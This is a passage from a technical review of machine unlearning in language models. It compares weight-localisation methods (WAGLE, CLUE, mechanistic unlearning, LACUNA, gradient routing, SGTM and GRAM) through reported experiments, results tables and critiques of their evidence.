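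and training minimises a forget loss and a retain loss as usual. Freezing most of the model should protect its other knowledge, and training the right part might also remove a fact more thoroughly. The methods in this section choose what to train by looking for the components that matter most.

### Choosing weights by their gradients

The gradient of a loss gives the effect of a small change to each weight. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, combine the gradients of the forget loss $\ell_f$ and the retain loss $\ell_r$ into a score for every weight:

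$$S_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first term estimates how much the forget loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The second accounts for how the model would then need to adjust to keep its retain loss low, and $\gamma$ roughly estimates how sharply that loss curves. WAGLE trains the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, and the choice of $\gamma$ strongly affects which weights these are. For TOFU and hazardous knowledge, Jia and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million. For unlearning the Harry Potter books, they used $10^4$, which brings the term close to zero.

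When Jia and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, training only the selected weights removed slightly more of it than training all the weights. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.2% to 50.3% when they trained only the selected weights, and to 37.5% when they trained all of them.

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang et al., 2024) introduces MemFlex, which trains whole modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retain gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that changes the unwanted facts is also likely to change the wanted ones. In one test, Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget the addresses and other private details of fictitious authors but remember public facts such as their awards. MemFlex scored 83.0% on forgetting and 81.8% on retention. Gradient ascent combined with training on the public facts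 scored 90.4% on forgetting and 66.0% on retention.

Both comparisons are with methods that train all the weights, so they don't show whether choosing weights by their gradients works better than choosing them at random.

### CLUE: sorting components with a logic solver

Some components matter for both the forget set and the retain set. In *CLUE*, published at ICLR 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate these from the components that matter for only one. They first find a circuit for each set, a small network of components and connections that reproduces the model's answers. They call the components "neurons", but each is much larger, such as an entire MLP layer or one matrix of an attention head.

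They then work out how the components in each circuit depend on one another. Some form an AND gate, where the circuit needs all of them, and others an OR gate, where any one is enough. Suppose that either component A or component B can produce the hazardous answers, and that a skill worth keeping needs both B and a third component, C. Removing the hazardous answers requires changing A and B, but keeping the skill requires preserving B and C. So A is a forget component, C is a retain component and B is in conflict. If the hazardous answers instead needed both A and B, and the skill needed only one of them, changing either A or B would be enough and there would be no conflict.

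A real circuit has too many gates to sort by hand, so CLUE writes the conditions as one logical formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. The solver finds an assignment with as few conflicts as possible. CLUE then freezes everything except the forget and conflict components. It trains the forget components for one pass through the data with only the forget loss, and the conflict components for five passes with both losses.

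Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on removing hazardous knowledge and toxic answers, each time with one of four skills as the retain set. The table gives the results, in percentages, for removing biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B while keeping its ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Preference optimisation trains the model to refuse, and the MEMIT row is for a version of that editor adapted for unlearning.

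| Method | Parameters changed | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on retained skill | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 64.5 | 72.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 100 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| MEMIT | 74.3 | 40.9 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
| WAGLE | 90.0 | 40.1 | 88.5 | 48.0 |
| CLUE | 56.2 | 38.3 | 99.5 | 49.9 |

CLUE had the best scores here and in most of the other combinations. But accuracy on the pronoun task, the skill to be retained, rose from 72.9% to 99.5%, so the model was still learning that task during unlearning. Accuracy on the other tasks is a better measure of damage, and it dropped by 12.5 points. Across all experiments, that accuracy started at 62.4% or 66.4% and ended between 38.8% and 49.9%. CLUE also changed more than half of the model's parameters, so it did not find a small region that holds the hazardous knowledge.

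### Locating the lookup stage instead of the output

CLUE builds its circuits from components that affect the model's output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024; ICML 2025), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to choose components for removing facts.

Guo and colleagues use the term output tracing for any method that scores components by their effect on the final answer. Examples include causal tracing and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many separate restorations. The alternative is to break recall into stages and find the components that carry out one of them. Guo and colleagues chose the fact lookup stage, in which MLP layers add properties of the subject to its hidden state. In the later extraction stage, other components turn one of those properties into an answer.

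Suppose a model has to forget that LeBron James plays basketball. Guo and colleagues expected output tracing to tend to select extraction components, because these affect the answer most directly. Training them could stop the model from completing "LeBron James plays the sport of" with "basketball". But the hidden state at his name would still carry that information, and a question in another format might bring it out. If training changed the lookup stage instead, the information would never reach the hidden state.

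They located this stage in two ways:

- For sports facts, they trained linear probes to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. The probes became much more accurate over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Guo and colleagues selected the MLP layers in those ranges. Some attention heads there also affected the information about the sport, but they left these out because earlier work had attributed lookup mainly to MLP layers.
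- CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single route between two components. They first found the components with a large direct effect on the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. They then corrupted the routes from each MLP layer to those components and selected the layers that changed the gap most.

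The path-patching method also measures changes in the final answer, but only along routes through the extraction stage. So for CounterFact, it differs less from output tracing than it first seems to.

Although Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to identify the lookup stage in GPT-2 XL, the two approaches did not select the same layers in Gemma-7B, where causal tracing gave its highest scores to later MLP layers. The overlap was greater in Gemma-2-9B. In one CounterFact experiment, the components chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the parameters in the lookup layers, compared with 9% for those chosen by attribution patching.

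### Results on sports facts and CounterFact

Most of the experiments edit facts instead of only removing them. Guo and colleagues changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes, or the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, in each of the three models. They fine-tuned the selected components on the new answers, on other facts that should stay the same and on ordinary text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters. Two further baselines, which trained all MLP layers or the whole model, had more.

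Every selection of components did about equally well on the prompts used in training, but the results differed when the researchers asked the same questions as multiple choice. For the edited athletes, training the lookup layers made the model choose the new sport more often than the other localisation methods did, by more than 40 points. On CounterFact, training these layers also did best on multiple choice, and usually on paraphrases.

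In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to forget the sport of every basketball player without giving it a new answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
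| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After unlearning that trained only the components found by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions, a clear case of suppression. Training only the lookup layers avoided this, but so did training the whole model. Both of these models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the answer "basketball". This rule is easy to learn because all the forgotten facts have the same answer.

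Guo and colleagues ran the relearning test on the athletes whose sports had been edited. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Random guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not evidence that the original facts survived.

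### Where the advantage shrank

The relearning result looks less impressive next to the other baselines. Training the lookup layers still worked best, but Guo and colleagues describe training the whole model, all MLP layers or random components as "competitive". The gap between 63% and 20% therefore shows mainly that causal tracing was a bad way to choose components. It is much weaker evidence that locating the lookup stage is better than unlearning without any localization.

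On other tasks, the relearning test could not compare the methods:

- When the edit moved all the players of one sport to golf, every model returned to full accuracy. A model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can simply apply the same answer to the rest, so this says nothing about what its weights still held. Most selections also did about equally well on this task before relearning, with only a slight advantage for the lookup layers on multiple choice.
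- On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test was too weak to separate the methods.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to check whether the edited athletes' original sports remained in the hidden states. After training on components chosen by output tracing, the probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. After training on the lookup layers, they recovered it much less accurately. Part of this difference was inevitable, because changing a late layer cannot affect the hidden states of earlier ones, and the lookup layers are where the probes had first detected the sport. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model removed the information about as well as training the lookup layers did.

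To control for the size of the change, they also trained masks that switched off individual weights within each selection, much as Bayazit and colleagues had done. At equal mask sizes, removing weights from the lookup layers again transferred best to multiple-choice questions. They then checked which stage each mask affected, to support their claim that output tracing targets extraction. In one comparison, the causal-tracing mask removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13% in the lookup layers, a difference too small to explain much.

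### What this answers about localisation

Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a causal trace hardly predicts how well an edit works at that layer. Guo and colleagues' results support this, since components chosen by output tracing often did no better than the whole model and sometimes did worse, but they argue that other kinds of localisation can still help. Unlike Hase and colleagues, they also tested whether an edit still holds under a new question format or after retraining. Guo and colleagues would also have found almost no difference between locations if they had tested only the original prompts.

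Guo and colleagues selected one group of layers for all the sports facts in a model. Their method therefore locates a stage of processing that many facts share, and it remains doubtful whether individual facts can be located. A simple rule such as "train the early MLP layers" might work just as well. They compared the lookup layers with randomly chosen MLP layers, but comparing them with a neighbouring block of the same size would have been a stricter test.

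Another simple rule, which doesn't require locating any facts, is to train the first matrices of MLP layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that these were the most effective targets. Training the second matrix, which ROME edits, did more general damage and contributed less to unlearning. A likely reason is that only the first matrix (and the gating matrix that many newer models have beside it) can make a neuron inactive. Retraining then sends no gradient through that neuron, so it cannot easily restore what the neuron did.

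Training may also move the located mechanism. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the group behind CLUE, tracked circuits during fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attention parts of the circuits changed a great deal, and the MLP parts less. On arithmetic, training only the components of the original circuit worked no better than training the same number of random ones. Training the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked much better, but finding that circuit requires doing the fine-tuning first.

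They also compared these choices on the biosecurity questions, with a set of science questions to retain:

| Components trained | Error on hazardous questions (%) | Accuracy on retained questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Original circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |

The circuit beat the random choice by about two points on each measure. Chen and colleagues say that localisation only seems effective because people test it on factual knowledge, where the circuits move little. But that is also a reason to expect localisation to work for unlearning facts. The small gain over the random choice is a more serious problem.

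### Forgetting a person in models that process images

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (August 2026) used causal tracing to choose which layers to train, then compared that choice with others. They wanted models that process both images and text to forget particular people without the use of a retain set, because collecting other people's data to protect the model's knowledge would create a new privacy risk.

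The models had learned invented profiles through fine-tuning. To trace a fact such as where someone lives, Ko and colleagues swapped the person's photograph or name for another person's, then restored parts of the original computation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLP layers 0 to 5 mattered most when the question included a name, and layers 7 to 12 when it included a face.

Ko and colleagues tested whether these layers store the information or only pass it on by transplanting weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which had never seen the profiles. This resembles the weight grafting of Nief and colleagues, except that the new weights act at every token. Transplanting the MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together, while transplanting the attention weights alone restored 58%. The gain per layer was greatest in layers 8 to 15, which partly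 overlap with the traced layers for faces. So the MLP weights hold much of what the model needs to answer, but the attention weights can supply some of the same information.

Another analysis compared the weights that matter for questions about identity with those that matter for questions about visible details, such as hair colour. The two sets overlapped least in the language model's MLP layers, so changing those layers should do the least damage to the model's vision.

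Ko and colleagues then applied NPO to different layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often its answers still contained correct information.

| Layers trained | People to forget (%) | People to retain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP layers with the strongest trace | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLP layers with a middling trace | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP layers with the weakest trace | 16.0 | 17.2 |
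| Random MLP layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with the strongest trace | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The layers with the strongest trace gave the best balance, which is direct evidence that causal tracing can help choose layers for unlearning. But the collapse after training random layers suggests that the training was too strong for them. A fairer comparison would adjust the training strength for each set of layers. The results also come from a single run.

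The full method, PAVA, adds a second loss that trains the model to keep its original answers about clothing, hair and other visible details in the same photographs. This lowered the model's score on the people it was meant to forget to 36.0%, while its score on the people it was meant to retain was 74.9%. When Ko and colleagues retrained the model on some of the forgotten people, its score on the rest rose by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 8.7 after ordinary NPO. They did not run this test with other sets of layers, so the resistance to relearning may not come from the choice of layers. PAVA worked less well when the model had to forget twice as many people, lowering Qwen2.5-VL's score on them only from 89% to 73%.

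The traced layers were nearly the same regardless of whom the model had to forget. Ko and colleagues repeated the trace in Qwen2.5-VL with four other groups of 25 people. The seven strongest layers were the same for three groups and differed by one layer for the fourth. The trace seems to have identified a stage that the model uses for everyone, as Guo and colleagues' probes did. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results for individual facts.

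## Tests with knowledge placed in known weights

All the localisation methods so far estimate where a model holds a fact, and the estimates are hard to check. Even if causal tracing and a gradient score point to the same layer, both may be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that it would be circular to treat the weights one method selects as the true location and grade other methods against them.

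Researchers can know which weights learned a new piece of information if they let only chosen weights change during training. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia injected new information into a small subset of weights and checked whether localisation methods could find that subset, but they did not use this setup to test unlearning. Two later studies did, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that knowing the right weights made no clear difference to unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues found that it helped a great deal.

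### Located regions against random ones

Before planting any knowledge, Lee and colleagues compared three existing localisation methods with random choice. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU, with 10% of the questions as the forget set. They used each localisation method to rank the value vectors of the MLP layers, then trained only the top 10% with NPO. One method, Activations, ranks a value vector by its length times how strongly its neuron fires on the forget examples. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. Lee and colleagues adapted both to rank value vectors, because MemFlex normally selects whole modules and WAGLE selects individual weights.

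Stronger unlearning removes more but also does more damage, so a comparison at a single point can favour either side of that trade-off. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each model until it had forgotten nearly all of the forget set, then mixed its weights with those of the original model in 21 different proportions. They summarised the resulting range of models with two scores:

- The balance score (AUES) uses extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. The score is the area under the curve that plots retention against forgetting, so higher is better.
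- The other score (MU95) is TOFU's forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. It is a logarithm, so zero would mean no detectable difference from a model that never saw the forget set.

| Value vectors trained | Llama: balance | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: balance | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −20.37 | | −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
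| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice had the best score in every column, though some of the margins were tiny. On Llama, it led WAGLE by 0.004 in the balance score, while different random selections varied by about 0.005. In follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE had a slightly better balance score when Lee and colleagues trained only 5% of the vectors or replaced NPO with RMU, but its forget quality was still worse. When they ran WAGLE in its original form, which trains the top 80% of individual weights, random weights again did slightly better on both scores.

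The random vectors needed a learning rate six times as high as the vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE to produce about the same amount of forgetting, a difference that Lee and colleagues do not discuss. Those two methods may well find vectors with more influence on the answers, but they did not produce a better balance between forgetting and retention.

### When the true region is known

The three methods may have failed because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones:

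1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. This model also served as the ideal for comparison.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, updating only those vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set in two ways. In the oracle condition, training could change only the vectors that had learned it. In the random condition, it could change only an equally large set of other vectors.

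They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning objectives. The new one is weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives the most weight to the tokens the model is most confident about. The table shows the balance scores.

| Objective | Llama: random | Llama: oracle | OLMo: random | OLMo: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
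| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

No difference in this score or in forget quality was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). The largest gap in forget quality was for NPO on Llama (−9.45 for random and −8.56 for oracle), but the results varied by more than that between seeds. Lee and colleagues repeated the NPO comparison on LUME, a set of 2,025 invented personal records, and again found almost no difference (0.473 for random and 0.482 for oracle).

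With five seeds, a small advantage for the oracle could have gone undetected. None of these models came close to the ideal in forget quality while keeping 95% of its utility. Even a score of −8.56 means a clearly detectable difference from the ideal. So the experiment compares two ways of forgetting partially, and knowing the correct location might have helped more with a better objective.

Ordinary unlearning objectives act on the model's output, and many different weight changes can produce the same output. Lee and colleagues therefore tried an objective that pushes the output of every MLP layer towards that of the ideal model. In Llama, training the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as training the vectors that had learned the facts. They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

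### LACUNA: personal data in scattered weights

LACUNA plants invented personal data in two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 synthetic people into six groups and gave each group its own non-overlapping mask, a random 5% of the model's individual weights. The masks left out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks.

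They then continued pretraining the models on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about these people and questions about them. Text about a person could update only the weights in that person's mask, while ordinary text could update every weight. Afterwards, they trained small additions to the last two layers so that the models would answer questions. The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from three others, so the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in different weights.

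The unlearning tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, with 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each type of information. The researchers used only facts that the model had demonstrably memorised.

The localisation precision score is based on how much, and in what direction, unlearning changed each weight. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget masks ranks higher on this measure than one randomly chosen from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each method's score is its best result across several ways of measuring the change.

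The tests covered SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, along with an oracle method, OracleGrad. OracleGrad applies gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning objectives, but can change only the weights in the forget masks. The table gives the results for email addresses. The recall columns show the percentage of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicted.

| Model | Method | Recall on forget set | Recall on retain set | Change in MMLU | Localisation precision |
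|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| OLMo 3 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| | MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| | SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| | OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

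None of the ordinary methods did appreciably better than chance at targeting the right weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only some parts of a model, but their precision was no better within those parts. OracleGrad's precision is high by construction, since it could change only the right weights. Its score presumably falls short of 1 because some of the weights it could change hardly moved.

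On the 7B model, MemFlex had the same recall scores as OracleGrad, and its precision was exactly 0.5. A model can therefore stop giving an answer without any targeted change to the weights that learned it, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. MemFlex's perfect retain score is misleading. The correct tokens were still the model's top choices, but its average probability for a complete correct answer had dropped to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad.

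Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They repeated the instruction tuning on each unlearned model, this time with data about people outside both the forget and retain sets, then asked about every forgotten person 200 times. A person's data counted as leaked if the model output it at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least.

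Precise targeting went with resistance to leaking for email addresses, but it wasn't necessary for phone numbers or driver's licences. For those numerical fields, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's precision was barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. Where SimNPO and OracleGrad did leak, they tended to leak the same people's data, so some facts may be harder to remove than others.

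The attack was also mild. If it followed the original tuning procedure exactly, it trained only the last two layers, which the masks did not cover. Training those layers can restore access to a suppressed fact, but retraining the whole model on part of the forget set might recover more.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that learned the forget set | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of individual weights, in attention and MLP layers |
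| Weights that learned the retain set | All | A separate 15% |
| What they compared | The same objective in the right and in random vectors | The oracle method with methods that use other objectives |
| Main outcome | Balance of forgetting and retention | The same, plus leakage after further tuning |

The most important difference is probably that, in Lee and colleagues' experiment, training random vectors scored as well as training the ones that had learned the forget set. In the random condition, those vectors stay frozen during unlearning, so whatever they stored is still there afterwards, and the model can only have learned to suppress it using other weights. The experiment therefore confirms that the usual scores can't distinguish suppression from erasure.

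Lee and colleagues did not test relearning, but the facts would probably return faster in the random condition, because further training would only need to undo the counteracting change. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, too, the choice of layers mattered mainly in harder tests such as retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also links a model's resistance to relearning with the location of the update. It proposes a score for how far the update concentrates on weights that matter for the forget set and avoids those that matter for the retain set, and argues that this score predicts robustness better than the total size of the update. Even if it does, moving the update to other weights might not make a model more robust.

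LACUNA's oracle also had an advantage because it could damage the forget masks without touching the weights trained on the retained people. In Lee and colleagues' models, training on the retain set had changed every weight, including the vectors later trained on the forget set, so knowing the right vectors did much less to protect the retained facts. Real models probably don't separate retained facts from the facts to be forgotten as cleanly as LACUNA's models do.

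LACUNA's forget and retain sets also covered different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep. Boglioni and colleagues chose this design because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind. But with this design, a method can succeed by disrupting email addresses in general, without singling out the right people.

The unit of masking seems less likely to explain the disagreement. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues found that masks made of whole neurons and attention heads could hold the data about as well as masks of scattered weights, but they did not compare the two for unlearning.

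A more serious problem is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex in its loss and training settings as well as in the weights it can change. Boglioni and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is gradient difference with the same settings on a random mask of equal size, or a run of gradient difference on all the weights. Without these, the low leakage could come from the correct location, from changing only 15% of the weights or from the loss. The conclusion that precise localisation makes unlearning robust is plausible, but LACUNA doesn't establish it. Lee and colleagues included the random control but didn't test for recovery, so neither study has both the control and the recovery test needed to settle the question.

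In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in image classifiers by training only the weights with large forget gradients, an equal number of random weights, or all the weights. They found the forgotten class equally recoverable from the model's internal representations in all three cases.

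### Is planted knowledge typical?

GPT-2 XL learned where the Space Needle is from many different texts, each of which could change any weight. Planted facts are learned under very different conditions, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained in the ordinary way. They confined the planted facts to 10% of the value vectors, partly because models could still learn the forget set about as well as when every weight could change.

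In LACUNA, the restriction made learning harder. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough data to be useful, and with 5% they memorised less than with no mask. This suggests that ordinary training would have spread the same data over more weights.

Randomly scattered weights are also an unfair target for AlphaEdit, which changes early-to-middle MLP layers because earlier research linked those layers to recall. Even a classifier trained to recognise the masked weights did little better than guessing. AlphaEdit's precision of 0.500 shows that it did not find the data Boglioni and colleagues had placed in randomly chosen weights, but it is weak evidence of how precisely AlphaEdit targets a fact from pretraining. Li and colleagues also found that editing methods in general seemed better suited to pretrained knowledge, and basic unlearning methods to fine-tuned knowledge.

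Planted facts may also be easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in models that process both images and text. It matched real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that the models had learned through fine-tuning. During unlearning, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster. The paper suggests that fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, while pretrained knowledge is entangled with other things the model relies on.

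Even among fine-tuned facts, the wording of the training text affects how easily a fact can be unlearned. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) taught models identical facts through different texts and then tried to unlearn some of them. A fact was much harder to remove on its own if it had appeared in the same passage as facts the model had to keep. To make later unlearning easier, the paper recommends describing each fact in several ways and keeping facts that may need removing in separate texts. LACUNA's data include articles, forum posts and reviews as well as questions, so they are closer to real training text than TOFU's question-answer pairs. However, the people they describe appear in no other text.

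### Gradient routing: choosing where a model learns

If a developer can choose which weights learn something, it may be possible to delete those weights later. The technique that LACUNA uses to plant data was originally meant for this. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed to control which parts of a network learn from which training examples. If a layer produces the activations $a$ and an example has the mask $m$, the network passes on

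$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot [a]_{\text{detach}}$$

Both terms contain the same activations, so the model's prediction does not change. But no gradient flows back through the detached part, so the example trains the network only through activations where the mask is 1.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that predicting "California" could send gradients through only one entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the training did not restrict gradients for those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region starts to specialise in a topic, it also helps to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn about the topic.

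Gradient routing can remove knowledge by routing unwanted material to extra neurons during training and then deleting those neurons. A test on children's stories used those that mentioned forests or trees as the forget set. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than data filtering, which leaves labelled stories out of the training data, but it also made the model worse on other stories. When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 of them. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU.

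Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. At first, deleting these neurons raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss remained 0.182 above its original value on virology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text, so the removal was fairly specific but not large.

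### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a stricter version of gradient routing that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before pretraining, it reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block as forget weights. All other weights are retain weights. It then treats each training example according to its label:

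| Training example | Prediction uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All weights | Forget weights |
| Labelled as retain | Retain weights, with forget weights set to zero | Retain weights |
| Unlabelled | All weights | All weights |

After training, SGTM permanently sets the forget weights to zero. The retain examples have already trained the model to work without those weights. No method that starts from a finished model has this advantage.

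The original gradient routing experiments blocked gradients at the activations. This also changed the gradients that reached earlier layers and still let forget examples update some weights outside the reserved region. For forget examples, SGTM instead computes all the gradients as usual and then discards those of the retain weights.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per block for Spanish, and varied how many of the Spanish stories had labels. Filtering got much worse as soon as it missed a few stories, whereas SGTM got worse slowly. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model without its forget weights performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained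 on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of less than 1%. Larger models leaked less, although the largest tested was the one with 64 million parameters.

They also found evidence of absorption. When they ran Spanish stories through the trained model without masking any gradients, the forget weights received stronger updates, relative to their size, than the retain weights.

In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each loss into the computing an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table shows the percentage by which this is less than a full training run.

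| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. On general knowledge, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, while the filtered models did better (hence the negative figures) because they were trained on more general text in place of the removed articles.

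To test for relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology reached that of an ordinary model. This took 50 steps (13 million tokens of biology) after RMU and 350 steps (92 million tokens) after SGTM. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with the strict one. The comparison with filtering is more informative because the filtered models had never trained on articles labelled as biology, and the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as they did.

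Some of this resistance could come from SGTM's slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make general performance similar, SGTM still ended up about level with the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which they interpret as a sign that it had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

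The model also never learned biology well. Before deletion, it did only as well on biology as an ordinary model would with 85% less computing. So the experiment partly tests preventing learning, not only storing knowledge and then removing it. In a looser version, with more forget neurons and fewer masked gradients, the figure was 30% before deletion and still reached 88% afterwards. Shilov and colleagues did not report how quickly this version relearned biology.

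### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each topic, and the developer can switch each module on or off. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general weights also learned from half of the batches on these topics, so the separation was looser than in SGTM's main experiments.

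Switching off a module nevertheless removed its topic almost as well as leaving the topic's data out of training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from a removed topic. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a model that had unlearned the topic after training, through a method called MaxEnt, returned almost to the level of an ordinary model. In separate runs with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap on the removed topic between GRAM and ordinary training widened as models got larger. Roland and colleagues note that larger models still knew more about the removed topic in absolute terms. They also note that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in production models.

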